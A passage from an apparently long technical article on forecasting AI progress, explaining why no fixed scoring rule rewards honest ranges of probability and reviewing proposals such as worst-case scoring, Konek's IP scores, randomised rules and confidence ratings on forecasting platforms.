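| 23% chance that everyone picks "rapid", otherwise nobody does | 23 | 0 | 0 to 100 | 23% |
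| Certain that 23% pick it | 23 | 23 | 23 to 23 | 0% |
| 60% chance that 38% pick it and 31% pick each of the others, otherwise nobody does | 23 | 38 | 0 to 38 | 60% |

The best report also depends on the scoring formula. One critic asked whether someone should answer 51 or 100 if they think there is a 51 per cent chance of a transformation so dramatic that every panellist will choose "rapid", and that otherwise none will. The best answer is the mean, 51, if the penalty is the squared error, and the median, 100, if the penalty is the distance between the answer and the outcome. If a survey asks for a single percentage without giving the formula, respondents have to guess which to report.

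The institute's original sentence would be nearly right if almost all panellists agreed once they had seen the evidence. The expected share of votes equals the probability that a panellist drawn at random in 2030 will choose the scenario. With near-total agreement, this is close to the probability that the scenario is the best match. But such agreement seems unlikely, because panellists already disagreed about the present. Some thought AI had reached the slow scenario by 2025, while critics thought that scenario described something close to human-level AI.

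By early December 2025 the institute had changed its report and its public summary. Both now state that the average expert thinks 23 per cent of panellists will say that the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario. The new wording is accurate, but the probabilities are still unknown because the survey didn't ask for them. Asking each member for the 10, 50 and 90 per cent quantiles of the vote share would have distinguished the three forecasters in the table, and the pinball loss could score those answers in 2030.

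## Why no fixed score rewards an honest range of probabilities

The vote share in LEAP's question is a number that panellists will produce in 2030, so an organiser can score a range against it. A forecaster's "10 to 40 per cent" chance that an AI system will pass some test by December cannot be scored this way, because the outcome can only be yes or no. Several mathematical results show that no fixed formula can give forecasters an incentive to report the width of such a range honestly.

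### Averaging over the range

Suppose the forecaster thinks every probability from 10 to 40 per cent is equally likely to be the right one. If the right probability is *q*, a report of *r* has an expected Brier penalty of *q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*². This is a straight line in *q*, so averaging it over the range gives the same result as using the middle value, 0.25:

0.25(1 − *r*)² + 0.75*r*².

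The lowest expected penalty is 0.1875, at *r* = 0.25. A second forecaster, who is sure that the right figure is 25 per cent, has the same expected penalty as the first for each possible report. Both do best to report 25 per cent, so the score does not reflect the difference between them.

An organiser could accept ranges as forecasts and extend the Brier score to cover them. The table shows four ways to do this, with each forecaster's expected penalty.

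| How the organiser scores a range | "25" | "10 to 40" | "0 to 100" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average penalty over the numbers in the range | 0.188 | 0.195 | 0.333 |
| Penalty of the least accurate number in the range | 0.188 | 0.323 | 1 |
| Penalty of the midpoint | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.25 |
| Penalty of the most accurate number in the range | 0.188 | 0.098 | 0 |

The first two methods penalise width, so both forecasters should say "25". The midpoint method ignores width, so "25" gets the same score as every range centred on it. The last method does not penalise width, so both forecasters should say "0 to 100 per cent", which always contains a perfect forecast.

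A cleverer formula would not help. Under any formula, a report earns one score if the answer is yes and another if it is no. Both forecasters weight the yes score by 0.25 and the no score by 0.75, so they have the same expected score for every possible report. If "25" is the best report for one of them, it is also the best report for the other.

Machine-learning researchers met the same obstacle when they tried to train models to output a distribution over probabilities instead of a single probability. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023) concludes that no meaningful scoring formula, for categorical or numerical outcomes, gives an incentive to report this kind of uncertainty faithfully. The paper's expected score averages over the probabilities that the forecaster thinks possible and then over the outcomes, so only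 the average probability matters, as in the example.

Some of the formulas Bengs and colleagues discuss add a penalty for being more definite than total ignorance, with a strength the designer chooses. Suppose an organiser starts from the average Brier penalty over a range of width *w* and adds 0.015 × ln(1/*w*). The part of the expected penalty that depends on width is then *w*²/12 − 0.015 ln *w*, which is lowest at *w* = 0.3. Both forecasters now get the lowest expected penalty by reporting "10 to 40 per cent", including the one who is sure of 25. The width they report depends on the organiser's choice of 0.015, not on their evidence.

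The two forecasters give different forecasts when one unknown probability governs many outcomes. If the system makes 100 attempts, each with the same unknown chance of success, the forecaster who is sure the chance is 25 per cent should give a central 80 per cent interval of about 20 to 31 successes, while the doubtful one should give about 13 to 38. The interval score rewards both for honesty because these are ranges for a count, which a question about a single event doesn't have.

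### Credal sets

So far, the doubtful forecaster has treated all the probabilities in the range as equally likely. Some philosophers and statisticians believe that the evidence often supports no such weighting, and that a rational person may then hold an unweighted set of probability distributions, called a credal set. For a yes/no question, this is a set of probabilities, such as all those from 10 to 40 per cent.

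Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring imprecise credences*, describe an urn with three red balls and seven of unknown colour. The chance of drawing a red ball is at least 30 per cent, and the evidence supports nothing more exact. Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, compares a coin known to be fair with a "mystery coin" whose chance of heads lies somewhere between 5 and 95 per cent. Averaging the possible chances gives 50 per cent for both coins. The philosopher Jim Joyce objects that anybody who says 50 per cent for the mystery coin acts as if they had a reason to rule out the other chances. On this view, the width of a range of probabilities shows how specific the evidence is.

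A credal set can have gaps. A forecaster might trust two models of AI progress, one giving 10 per cent and the other 40, and have no basis for choosing between them or for thinking that the truth lies between them. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler treat this pair as a different belief from the whole range from 10 to 40 per cent. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, treat the pair and the range as equivalent, because the highest and lowest expected scores of any report occur at the ends of the range.

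Without weights on the probabilities in the set, a report has a separate expected score for each probability and no single expected score overall. Suppose the set runs from 10 to 40 per cent and the organiser uses the Brier score, where lower is better. The table gives the expected penalties at the two ends.

| Report | If the right probability is 10% | If the right probability is 40% |
|---|---|---|
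| 20% | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 30% | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.34 | 0.28 |

A report of 30 per cent dominates a report of 60 because its expected score is better under every probability in the set. Neither 20 nor 30 dominates the other, so the forecaster has no way to rank them. Dominance therefore rules out single numbers outside the range but gives no guidance about those inside it.

### The impossibility proof

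Singh and colleagues use dominance to extend proper scoring rules to credal sets. A rule is proper if, for any set a forecaster holds, honestly reporting that set gives an expected score at least as good as any other report's under every distribution in the set. It is strictly proper if the honest report also has a better expected score than any given alternative under at least one of those distributions. When the set contains a single distribution, these are the ordinary definitions.

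Extending the Brier score to ranges shows the problem. A forecaster who knows nothing would honestly report "0 to 100 per cent". To reward honesty, the score must treat that report at least as well as "0" if the right probability is 0, and at least as well as "100" if it is 100. Those two reports have no penalty in those cases, so "0 to 100" must have no penalty whether or not the event happens. But then a forecaster who believes the probability is exactly 25 per cent expects a penalty of 0.1875 for saying so and none for claiming total ignorance.

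Replacing the Brier score with another fixed score does not help. Here, a higher score is better. Each report gets one score after a yes and another after a no, so its expected score is a straight line when plotted against the probability of a yes.

1. The forecaster who knows nothing must do at least as well with "0 to 100" as with any other report, under every probability. The line for "0 to 100" is therefore never below the line for any other report.
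2. A forecaster who believes exactly 25 per cent must do at least as well with "25" as with "0 to 100" when the probability is 25 per cent. By step 1 the line for "25" cannot be higher there, so the two lines meet.
3. Two different straight lines that meet at 25 per cent cross there, which would put the line for "25" above the line for "0 to 100" on one side. Step 1 forbids this, so the lines are the same. The reports "25" and "0 to 100" earn equal payments after a yes and equal payments after a no.
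4. The same argument covers every exact probability between 0 and 100 per cent. It also covers ranges. A forecaster whose range is 10 to 40 must do at least as well with "10 to 40" as with "25" when the probability is 25 per cent. The line for "10 to 40" therefore also meets the line for "0 to 100" at that point, and by step 3 they are the same.

The organiser can still pay more after a yes than after a no, but the payment does not depend on the forecaster's report. If a forecaster believes the probability is 25 per cent, a strictly proper rule would have to pay them more on average for reporting "25" than for "0 to 100", so no such rule exists.

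This is Theorem 4.2 of Singh and colleagues, who prove it for any number of outcomes and conclude that a proper rule must give all forecasts the same score. The argument leaves one small exception, because the lines for the exact reports "0" and "100" need only meet the line for "0 to 100" at its ends. A proper rule could therefore penalise someone who called an event impossible if it then happened, but it must give all other reports the same score.

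The proof also shows why a score that works for exact probabilities cannot treat ignorance in this way. Under the Brier score, forecasters benefit from learning more because an honest forecaster's expected penalty is a curved function of the probability. In the proof, the best expected payment is a straight line, so a forecaster would gain nothing by learning whether the right figure was 10 or 40 per cent.

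### Scores that change smoothly

Singh and colleagues set a demanding standard, under which an honest report must be at least as good as its rivals for every probability in the set. Other impossibility results use a weaker standard but make more assumptions about the score. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no continuous, real-valued scoring rule is strictly proper for ranges of probabilities. A rule is continuous if a small change in the range never makes the score jump.

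Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler generalise this result. They allow a belief to be any set of probabilities and show that the following assumptions contradict one another:

- The penalty is a single number that depends only on the belief and on whether the event happened.
- Similar ranges receive similar penalties.
- If one belief is at least as accurate as another whatever happens, anybody who finds the less accurate one reasonable must also accept the more accurate one.
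- From the point of view of a rational person, only their own belief is reasonable.

The last assumption, which they call strict immodesty, plays the role of strict properness. Suppose two different ranges had the same penalty after a no. One of them would have a penalty at least as low as the other's after a yes, so it would be at least as accurate whatever happened. Somebody who held the other range would have to accept this one as reasonable, which strict immodesty forbids. So no two ranges can have the same penalty after a no.

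A continuous penalty cannot give every range a different value. Suppose that after a no, the range "10 to 40" has a penalty of 0.1 and "20 to 60" has a penalty of 0.2. A forecaster can move from the first to the second by raising the lower end first, passing through "20 to 40", or by raising the upper end first, passing through "10 to 60". The penalty changes continuously along both routes, so it equals 0.15 somewhere on each, and two different ranges share that penalty. Single probabilities don't have this problem because there is only one route from 10 per cent to 40.

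Allowing a few jumps would not help either. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler show that the penalty would have to jump at ranges arbitrarily close to any given range. Their result also covers infinite penalties, which the log score can impose. Unlike Seidenfeld and colleagues, they do not need to assume that a person with an exact probability maximises expected score.

### Every range scores like a single number

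An organiser would achieve little by giving up strictness and asking only that an honest range be one of the best reports. By Schoenfield's theorem, every range for a yes/no question must receive the same score as some exact probability, whichever way the question resolves.

Under the Brier score, for example, where lower is better, penalties for exact probabilities cover every value from 0 to 1. So whatever penalty the organiser gives "10 to 40" after a no, some exact probability gets the same penalty. Suppose the range is penalised like an exact 20 per cent after a no and like an exact 30 per cent after a yes. The table compares this with the opposite choice and with the exact forecast "25".

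| Report | Penalty after a no | Penalty after a yes |
|---|---|---|
| "25" | 0.0625 | 0.5625 |
| "10 to 40", scored as 20 after a no and 30 after a yes | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| "10 to 40", scored as 30 after a no and 20 after a yes | 0.09 | 0.64 |

Whether the answer turns out to be yes or no, the scoring in the second row gives somebody who believes exactly 25 per cent a better score for claiming the range, and the scoring in the third row gives somebody who honestly holds the range a better score for saying "25". The only way to avoid both problems is to give the range the same score as a single number, using the same number for a yes as for a no. The forecaster can then report that number instead of the range and get the same score.

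Schoenfield needs few assumptions for this result. Scores are numbers with a fixed best value and a fixed worst value, and the latter excludes the unmodified log score. They vary continuously across exact probabilities but need not do so across ranges. If a coherent belief, exact or imprecise, scores worse than another on one outcome, it scores better on the other.

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler reach the same conclusion after relaxing strict immodesty to require only that a rational person's own belief be among the reasonable ones. They assume continuity across ranges and some conditions on accuracy, including that adding less accurate probabilities to a range cannot improve its score. They also show that the single probability with the same score as a range lies inside that range. Scoring a range by its midpoint meets all their conditions and gives "0 to 100 per cent" the same score as "50 per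 cent".

Schoenfield's proof covers only questions with two possible answers. In *Accuracy and Credal Imprecision*, Berger and Das extend the result to questions with more answers by adding further conditions on accuracy. They find that every credal set has an equally accurate exact counterpart, and that many sets do worse than some exact forecast whichever answer is correct.

The results differ in what they demand of an honest report and of the score.

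| Result | What honesty must achieve | What the score must be like | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane | The honest range is strictly the best report | Real numbers, continuous | No such score exists |
| Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler | The honest range is the only reasonable report | Numbers, possibly infinite, continuous | No such score exists |
| Schoenfield | No other report is at least as good on both outcomes and better on one | Bounded numbers, continuous for exact probabilities | Every range scores like an exact probability |
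| Singh and colleagues | The honest range is at least as good as any other report under every probability in it | No continuity needed | All reports score the same, apart from claims of certainty |

### Do the results count against imprecise belief?

According to Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, Richard Pettigrew and Hannes Leitgeb see the impossibility theorem as another reason to reject imprecise belief. If beliefs should aim at accuracy, and an exact probability is always at least as accurate as a range, nobody can be required to hold the range.

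But a tie in accuracy doesn't favour the exact probability either, as Schoenfield shows with the two coins. Suppose somebody gives the mystery coin a range of 5 to 95 per cent for heads, and so for tails. If accuracy depends only on how much confidence the person gives to the truth and to the falsehood, the range is as accurate after heads as after tails. An exact 50 per cent is also as accurate after one result as after the other. So if either the range or the 50 per cent were more accurate after heads, it would also be more accurate after tails, and the other would be dominated. Schoenfield assumes that honest beliefs are never dominated, so neither is more accurate than the other. This holds even if the organiser doesn't measure accuracy with numbers. Accuracy therefore cannot require somebody to say 50 per cent, even for the coin they know is fair.

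People who reject imprecise belief can escape this conclusion by dropping the assumption that honest ranges are never dominated. They can then adopt a score that always penalises ranges, but the penalty follows from their view and is not evidence for it. *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*, by Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield, points out an odd consequence of the tie. On the standard accounts of accuracy, a person can rationally switch between an exact probability and a range, in either direction, without new evidence. The paper proposes a different account, under which arbitrary switches from an exact probability to a range are always irrational, while switches the other way can be rational.

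Schoenfield also doubts that credal sets describe a real state of mind, since there is no agreed theory of how someone who holds one would act differently. Schoenfield suggests that how confident a person is, or should be, may be indeterminate, so doubting credal sets does not commit anyone to an answer such as 0.63451 for the chance that a candidate wins an election.

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler draw another lesson, that accuracy scores measure the wrong thing. Someone who has flipped a coin many times and judged it fair has much better evidence than someone who has never seen it, but evidence and accuracy are different properties of a belief. In their example, a historian knows that the US president Chester Arthur wore mutton chops, and someone else believes it only because they think every 19th-century president did. Their beliefs about Arthur are equally accurate.

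A forecaster who has studied every evaluation of an AI system and one who has read a single headline may both say 25 per cent, and they will get the same score on that question. The better-informed forecaster should score better over many questions, but a range is meant to show how good the evidence behind one particular forecast is, and that forecast's score cannot be used to check this.

Joyce prefers to give up the idea that the accuracy of a range is a single number. The Brier penalty for "10 to 40 per cent" would then also be a range, from 0.36 to 0.81 after a yes and from 0.01 to 0.16 after a no. An exact forecast of 25 per cent gets 0.56 or 0.06, which falls inside those ranges, so nobody could say which forecast did better. A platform that has to rank its members cannot use such a score. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler add that the argument would be just as much a reason to give up single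 numbers for exact beliefs. Somebody with exact beliefs about two subjects may be accurate on one and inaccurate on the other, and combining the two into a single figure depends on which subject matters more.

A more sceptical response is that no theorem about accuracy settles the matter alone. *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence* argues that only some combinations of accuracy measure and decision rule recommend imprecise belief. The verdict therefore depends on which measure and rule supporters and opponents choose beforehand.

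Singh and colleagues attribute this result to the forecaster's indecision. A forecaster with a credal set can rank only some reports against each other, so requiring the honest report to be at least as good as all the others requires a ranking that the forecaster does not have. This matters most in step 1 of the proof, which requires "0 to 100" to do at least as well as "25" even if the right probability is exactly 25 per cent. A forecaster who knows nothing has no reason to expect that. A weaker standard would be that no other report has a better expected score under every probability in the set. Scoring the midpoint with the Brier score meets that standard.

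Relaxing the standard is not enough, though, because the midpoint rule also gives an honest "10 to 40" and an honest "25" the same score. The theorems of Schoenfield and of Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler do not use Singh and colleagues' dominance requirement, but they still imply that the width of a range goes unrewarded. An organiser who wants to reward width has to give up something else, such as using one formula for every forecaster or fixing the score for each report and outcome in advance. Randomised scores and scores built on the Hurwicz rule, which weighs the best case against the worst, each do so in a different way.

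## Proposals for rewarding a range of probabilities

A forecaster who gives an AI system a 10 to 40 per cent chance of passing some test by December needs a way to combine the expected scores for the probabilities in that range before deciding what to report. Some researchers propose that the organiser announce an aggregation rule in advance, such as taking the worst case. Others propose that the organiser draw the rule at random after the forecaster has reported. A platform can also ask a different question that an outcome can settle, or let forecasters state how confident they are.

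### Scoring by the worst case

Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, score a forecast by the decision it leads to. They imagine a cautious user choosing among actions whose losses depend on the outcome.

1. For each action, the user works out the expected loss under every probability in the range and notes the highest.
2. The user takes the action whose highest expected loss is smallest.
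3. The forecast's score is the loss that this action turns out to bring.

If the loss is the Brier penalty and the action is a single number *r*, the expected penalty when the right probability is *q* is *r*² + *q*(1 − 2*r*), which rises with *q* whenever *r* is below one half. For the range 10 to 40, the worst case is therefore 40 per cent, and the user's best choice is to act on 40, with an expected penalty of 0.24. The forecast "10 to 40" gets the same score as a plain "40", and so do "0 to 40" and "30 to 40". Every range that includes 50 gets the same score as "50".

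A forecaster who shares the user's caution can do no better than report the honest range, but reporting "40" does just as well. A forecaster who averages over the range expects a penalty of 0.21 for "10 to 40" and 0.1875 for "25", and so has a reason to hide the width of the range. Fröhlich and Williamson prove more generally that if the organiser knows the user's losses, reporting the probability in the range that makes the outcome hardest to forecast does as well as reporting the range, provided that only one action is best at that probability.

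The range becomes useful when several users with different losses rely on the same forecast. Suppose a bank will lose £1 million if the AI system passes the test, unless the bank has paid £0.3 million for protection. A startup can spend £0.3 million on a product that will earn £1 million if the system passes and nothing otherwise. Both spend the money if they are given a single probability above 30 per cent, and neither does if it is below 30, so no single number leads only the bank to spend. Given "10 to 40", a cautious bank buys protection because the chance may be 40 per cent, and a cautious startup keeps its money because the chance may be 10.

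An organiser could score the forecast on the two decisions together. Reporting the range costs £0.3 million in total whatever happens. Across the probabilities in the forecaster's range, reporting a single number below 30 has an expected cost of up to £0.4 million, and reporting one above 30 has an expected cost of up to £0.5 million, so a cautious forecaster strictly prefers to report the range. The reward is crude, because every range with 30 per cent inside it gets the same score, but Fröhlich and Williamson show that for any two different ranges, there is some set of losses under which the correct one does strictly better.

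### When the best score is badly calibrated

With exact probabilities, the forecast with the best expected score is also calibrated. Fröhlich and Williamson find that this can fail when the data may come from several sources. In their definition of calibration, the forecaster insures users against the loss they will suffer by relying on the forecast, and charges the highest expected loss that the forecast implies. The forecast is calibrated if that price just covers the claims when the least favourable source is the true one.

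Suppose a forecaster doesn't know which of two developers built an AI system. The first developer's systems pass half of all coding tests and no biology tests, while the second's pass half of all biology tests and no coding tests. The forecaster answers equally many questions on each subject. Answering 25% to every question gives the best worst-case Brier score, an average penalty of 0.1875 whichever developer built the system. But if the first did, the average penalty is 0.31 on coding questions and only 0.06 on biology questions, so insurance against the coding penalties would be far underpriced at 0.1875 per question.

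The honest range on every question is 0% to 50%. A cautious user acts on 50% and gets a penalty of 0.25 each time, exactly as the forecast implied. So the range is calibrated but has the worse score.

Fröhlich and Williamson found the same conflict in US census data, where they predicted whether a person had a job and treated the 50 states as possible sources. They fitted one simple model to each state and used the 50 predictions together as the range. The ranges almost never understated the losses that followed, whereas some single-number forecasts understated them badly. In one test, the loss was 0.3 for wrongly predicting that a person had a job and 0.7 for wrongly predicting that they did not. The ranges had an average loss of 0.127 in their worst state, against 0.105 for a model trained to account for those unequal losses. An organiser who ranks forecasters by worst-case score would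 have preferred that model, even though it understated its losses more.

### Mixing the best and worst cases

Konek (2019), in *IP Scoring Rules*, proposes a compromise between the most and least accurate numbers in the range:

score = α × (lowest penalty in the range) + (1 − α) × (highest penalty in the range)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. If α is 1, everybody should report "0 to 100". If α is 0.5 or less, Konek shows that every range wider than a single number scores worse than some other report whatever happens, so only single numbers are safe to report. Between these extremes, the score favours ranges of a certain width. The table uses the Brier penalty and α = 0.7, and lower scores are better.

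| Report | Score after a no | Score after a yes |
|---|---|---|
| "25" | 0.0625 | 0.5625 |
| "20 to 30" | 0.055 | 0.535 |
| "10 to 40" | 0.055 | 0.495 |
| "0 to 100" | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A forecast of "10 to 40" scores better than "25" whether or not the event happens, so even a forecaster who is sure of 25 per cent has an incentive to report a wide range. A forecaster who believes "20 to 30" also has an incentive to report "10 to 40", which scores the same if the event doesn't happen and better if it does.

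α determines the favoured width. With α = 0.7, a forecaster who believes *q* gets the best expected score from a range whose lower and upper ends have 3/7 and 7/3 times the odds of *q*. That range is about 12.5 to 44 per cent for a belief of 25 per cent, and 30 to 70 per cent for a belief of 50 per cent. Two forecasters who believe the same *q* will therefore report the same range, even if their evidence is very different.

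Konek accepts this. On his account, two people can respond to the same evidence with different ranges because one cares more about avoiding error and the other about getting close to the truth. He suggests that organisers find out each forecaster's attitude and choose α to suit. Ordinary proper scores already need similar tailoring when forecasters dislike risk. In Konek's example, a person has £3 and satisfaction that rises with the logarithm of their money. They believe that three outcomes have chances of 10, 20 and 70 per cent. If the organiser deducts the Brier penalty from the £3, this person does best to report 13.6, 24.3 and 62.1 per cent.

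But tailoring α requires the organiser to know more than tailoring to risk does. Each range, apart from complete certainty, is safe to report under only one value of α. That value is about 0.57 for "20 to 30" and about 0.71 for "10 to 40". An organiser who knew which value to use would already know roughly how wide the forecaster's range would be.

*Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts* (Konek, 2023) instead bases its score on the bets a forecaster would accept. In a simple example, a ticket pays £1 if the event happens and can be bought or sold at any price from nothing to £1. Someone whose range is 10 to 40 per cent would buy at any price below 10p, sell at any price above 40p and decline to trade in between. They can err by accepting a bet that loses or by declining one that would have won. The score is a weighted sum of these two kinds of error.

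If we count one ticket at each price, the total is proportional to the 2019 score based on the Brier penalty. Setting α at 0.7 counts £1 lost on an accepted bet as heavily as £2.33 of missed winnings. By choosing α, the organiser therefore decides how much forecasters should fear bad bets, which is why α determines the width of the range they report.

Konek thinks some misreporting under such scores may help. If an expert is so afraid of error that their ranges are uninformative, a score that pushes them to be more definite could elicit useful information. Public health officials might instead want a score that pushes forecasters to be less definite. This is a reasonable argument for an organiser who needs usable forecasts, but using such scores means giving up on learning how unsure the forecaster really is. Konek calls the theory "still in its infancy", and his general construction rests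 partly on two unproved conjectures.

Konek has also sketched a prediction market in which traders revise a published range, receiving the score of the new range and paying the score of the old one. With the score in the table, a trader who knew nothing about the question could move the range from "20 to 30" to "10 to 40", losing nothing if the answer is no and gaining 0.04 if it is yes.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, who proved one of the impossibility results, propose a lexicographic score instead of a single number. It compares forecasts on one figure first and uses a second only to break ties. The score is strictly proper for a range on a single event if the forecaster judges reports by their worst case. However, tournaments need scores that can be added up over many questions, and Konek objects that standard methods for training AI models need a single, smoothly changing number.

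### Drawing the rule after the report

Singh and colleagues first show that under any fixed aggregation rule that never ranks a dominated report above the one that dominates it, an honest range can be one of the best reports but never the only best one. Their solution is to keep the rule secret until the forecaster has reported. The organiser announces only how likely each rule is, then draws one, uses it to make a decision with the reported range, and pays the forecaster a share of the result.

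In a simple version for a yes/no question, the forecaster reports a range of probabilities. The organiser draws a number uniformly at random from 0 to 1, finds the point that fraction of the way along the range, and gives that point an ordinary Brier score. If the forecaster reports 10 to 40 per cent, the organiser scores 25 per cent when the draw is 0.5 and 37 per cent when it is 0.9.

Singh and colleagues assume that the forecaster weighs their own range by the same draw. When the draw is 0.9, a forecaster who believes "10 to 40" judges the result as if the right probability were 37 per cent. If they report that range, the organiser always scores the same probability that the forecaster uses to judge the result, and the expected penalty is the average of *q*(1 − *q*) over the range, which is 0.18. Reporting "25" adds the average squared distance between 25 per cent and the points of the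 range, which is 0.0075. The honest range therefore has a lower expected penalty than "25" or any other range.

Forecasters who hold the same range but reason differently should report something else.

| How the forecaster judges a report | "10 to 40" | "25" | "40" |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the same draw as the organiser | **0.180** | 0.1875 | 0.210 |
| By the average probability, 25 per cent | 0.195 | **0.1875** | 0.210 |
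| By the worst probability in the range | 0.270 | 0.2625 | **0.240** |

The numbers are expected Brier penalties, and bold marks the best report in each row. A forecaster who averages first loses 0.0075 by reporting the range honestly, the same amount the first forecaster gains. A cautious forecaster should report "40".

The first row is hard to defend as a way of reasoning about a single event. The draw happens after the report and is unrelated to whether the AI system passes its test, so a draw of 0.9 is no evidence for 37 per cent. Whatever the right probability is, even if it lies at one end of the range, "10 to 40" has an expected penalty 0.0075 higher than "25". The gain of 0.0075 exists only in the forecaster's own calculation. Over many such questions, a forecaster who reports ranges will finish behind one who reports midpoints, and a member who checks the leaderboard will notice.

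The assumption suits a team better. Singh and colleagues point out that a range can be the collective report of several people who disagree. If one member believes the probability is 10 per cent and another believes it is 40 per cent, and the organiser scores the number of a randomly chosen member, each has good reason to want their own number included. But the organiser is then scoring two exact forecasts, and the width of the range shows only how far the two people disagree.

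### Asking for something that can be checked

Weather services publish the chance of rain in bands such as "10 to 20 per cent", and organisers can score these with proper scoring rules. Mitchell and Ferro, in *Proper Scoring Rules for Interval Probabilistic Forecasts*, assume that the forecaster has one exact probability in mind and must choose a band from a fixed list. Scoring the band's midpoint with the Brier score works only if all the bands are equally wide. With bands of 0 to 10 and 10 to 50, the midpoints are 5 and 30, so a forecaster who believes 15 per cent is closer to the first midpoint and can expect a better score by choosing the wrong band.

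Mitchell and Ferro derive every scoring rule under which forecasters expect to do best by choosing the range that contains their own probability. In the simplest, a forecaster who moves up past the 10 per cent boundary gains 0.9 of a point if the event happens and loses 0.1 if it doesn't, so moving up is worthwhile only for someone who thinks the event is more than 10 per cent likely. Each boundary works in the same way. The method is sound, but the organiser sets the width of each range, so a wide range doesn't show that the forecaster was unsure.

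A platform can learn how uncertain a forecaster is by asking for quantiles of the quantity that determines the event. If the event is METR's time horizon passing a threshold, the forecaster can give the 10, 50 and 90 per cent quantiles in hours, and scoring them with the pinball loss rewards honest answers. If the uncertainty is about an AI system's success rate, the platform can ask for quantiles of the number of successes in 100 attempts.

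For one-off events that do not depend on an underlying quantity, a platform can ask forecasters to predict their own later forecast. Suppose two forecasters both give a probability of 25 per cent in June. One is waiting for an evaluation that will move their forecast to 10 or 40 per cent by October, with equal chances. The other expects no news before December. An honest central 80 per cent interval for the October forecast is "10 to 40" for the first and "25 to 25" for the second, and the interval score can be used to distinguish between the two forecasters.

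The bank in the earlier example could use this. If it has to decide in June, when the probability is 25 per cent, it goes without protection and expects to lose £0.25 million. If it can wait until October, it pays £0.3 million for protection if the forecast is 40 per cent, and goes without and expects to lose £0.1 million if the forecast is 10 per cent. The average is £0.2 million, so the delay is worth £50,000. If the second forecaster had been right that no news was coming, waiting would have been worth nothing.

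A range of this kind measures how much the forecaster expects to learn by a certain date. A forecaster who has very poor evidence and expects to get no more by then should report a range of zero width, so the width is a poor guide to the quality of the current evidence.

Cheating is also easy, because the forecaster controls the later forecast. The first forecaster could report "25 to 25" in June and repeat 25 in October whatever the evaluation shows. This improves the interval score by 0.3 and worsens the October Brier score by an average of 0.0225, so the forecaster gains overall if the interval score has more than 7.5 per cent of the Brier score's weight. A platform can prevent this by asking for a range for the community's October forecast, which one member can hardly change. But the range then describes how much the community's forecast will change, and a member with private evidence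 may expect very little change.

| What the platform asks for | What a wide answer means | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantiles of the time horizon in hours | The figure is hard to predict | Prepare for both high and low figures |
| Successes in 100 attempts | The success rate is poorly known | Judge how far to rely on the system in repeated use |
| The community's forecast in October | Important news is likely by then | Decide whether to wait |

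### Confidence, stakes and passes

Users of forecasting sites often ask for a simpler remedy, a box for stating how confident they are in a forecast. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock, which won a forecasting tournament run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, tried something similar. According to Metaculus staff, it didn't work and the project abandoned it. They didn't say why, but simple arithmetic shows that such schemes easily fail when confidence affects the score.

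Suppose a platform multiplies each score by a stake from 1 to 5 that the forecaster chooses. If the score is a penalty, everybody should choose 1. If it is Metaculus' baseline score, everybody should choose 5, because an honest forecaster never expects a negative baseline score. A forecaster who gives an event a 25 per cent chance expects about 19 points before the stake is applied, and one who gives it a 90 per cent chance expects about 53.

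The platform could charge for stakes at a rate that rises with their size, so that a forecaster's best stake is proportional to their expected score. A forecaster at 90 per cent would then stake 2.8 times as much as one at 25 per cent. But the expected score depends only on the stated probability, so the platform could calculate the stake itself. A forecaster who is sure of 25 per cent would choose the same stake as one who reaches 25 by averaging a range of 10 to 40. Stakes on a score relative to other members, such as the peer score, do add information, because they show how much better than the crowd a member expects to do. But a member can have a large advantage over a badly informed crowd and still know very little.

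Letting people pass on a question runs into a similar difficulty. If passing carries a fixed Brier penalty of 0.2, a forecaster with an exact belief should pass whenever that belief lies between about 28 and 72 per cent. This removes the forecasts nearest to 50 per cent, including that of somebody who is certain that a coin is fair. A forecaster who is sure of 25 per cent will answer, and so will one who averages the range "10 to 40". One who looks at the worst case of that range will pass, because the lowest expected penalty they can guarantee by answering is 0.24. So passing can reveal doubt in cautious people, but the platform cannot tell these passes from those based on a well-founded belief near 50 per cent. The platform also loses forecasts on the questions that people find hardest.

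A platform can use forecasters' confidence ratings without awarding points for them. If it asks for a rating from 1 to 5, it can check after a few hundred questions whether forecasts with high ratings scored better and, if they did, give such forecasts more weight in the combined forecast. Forecasters then have little to gain by exaggerating their confidence, but also little reason to take the rating seriously.

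### One number, with a range beside it

The strictest policy is to ask for only one probability. Platforms have good formulas for scoring one, but none for scoring the width of a range about a single event. Someone facing only one decision usually acts as if on one number anyway, as a cautious user does by treating "10 to 40 per cent" as 40. Unscored ranges also make it easy for forecasters to avoid being proved wrong, since almost no outcome would damage the reputation of someone who said "5 to 95 per cent".

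But a single number leaves out what the bank and the startup need, and it doesn't show how good the evidence behind it is. A stated range may be the only sign of how good the evidence is until enough questions have resolved to give each forecaster a track record, which can take years for questions about AI.

A platform can collect both a single probability and a range if it scores only the probability, so that nobody gains or loses points by being frank about the range. The range needs a fixed meaning, or each member will choose a different one. "Where do you expect your forecast to be in October, with 80 per cent confidence?" is a good candidate, because the platform can later count how often the October forecasts fell inside the range. Forecasters would gain no points by refusing to update in October to stay within their range, and refusing would make their scored probability less accurate.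 A member whose later forecasts keep landing far outside the stated range has been too sure of their own opinion, and readers can see that from the record without a scoring penalty.

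## How wide the ranges of people and language models are

People and language models usually give ranges that are too narrow for the probability they attach to them, which psychologists call overprecision. Many ranges in forecasts of AI progress have also been too low, and widening a range is a poor way to correct that.

### Ranges for facts

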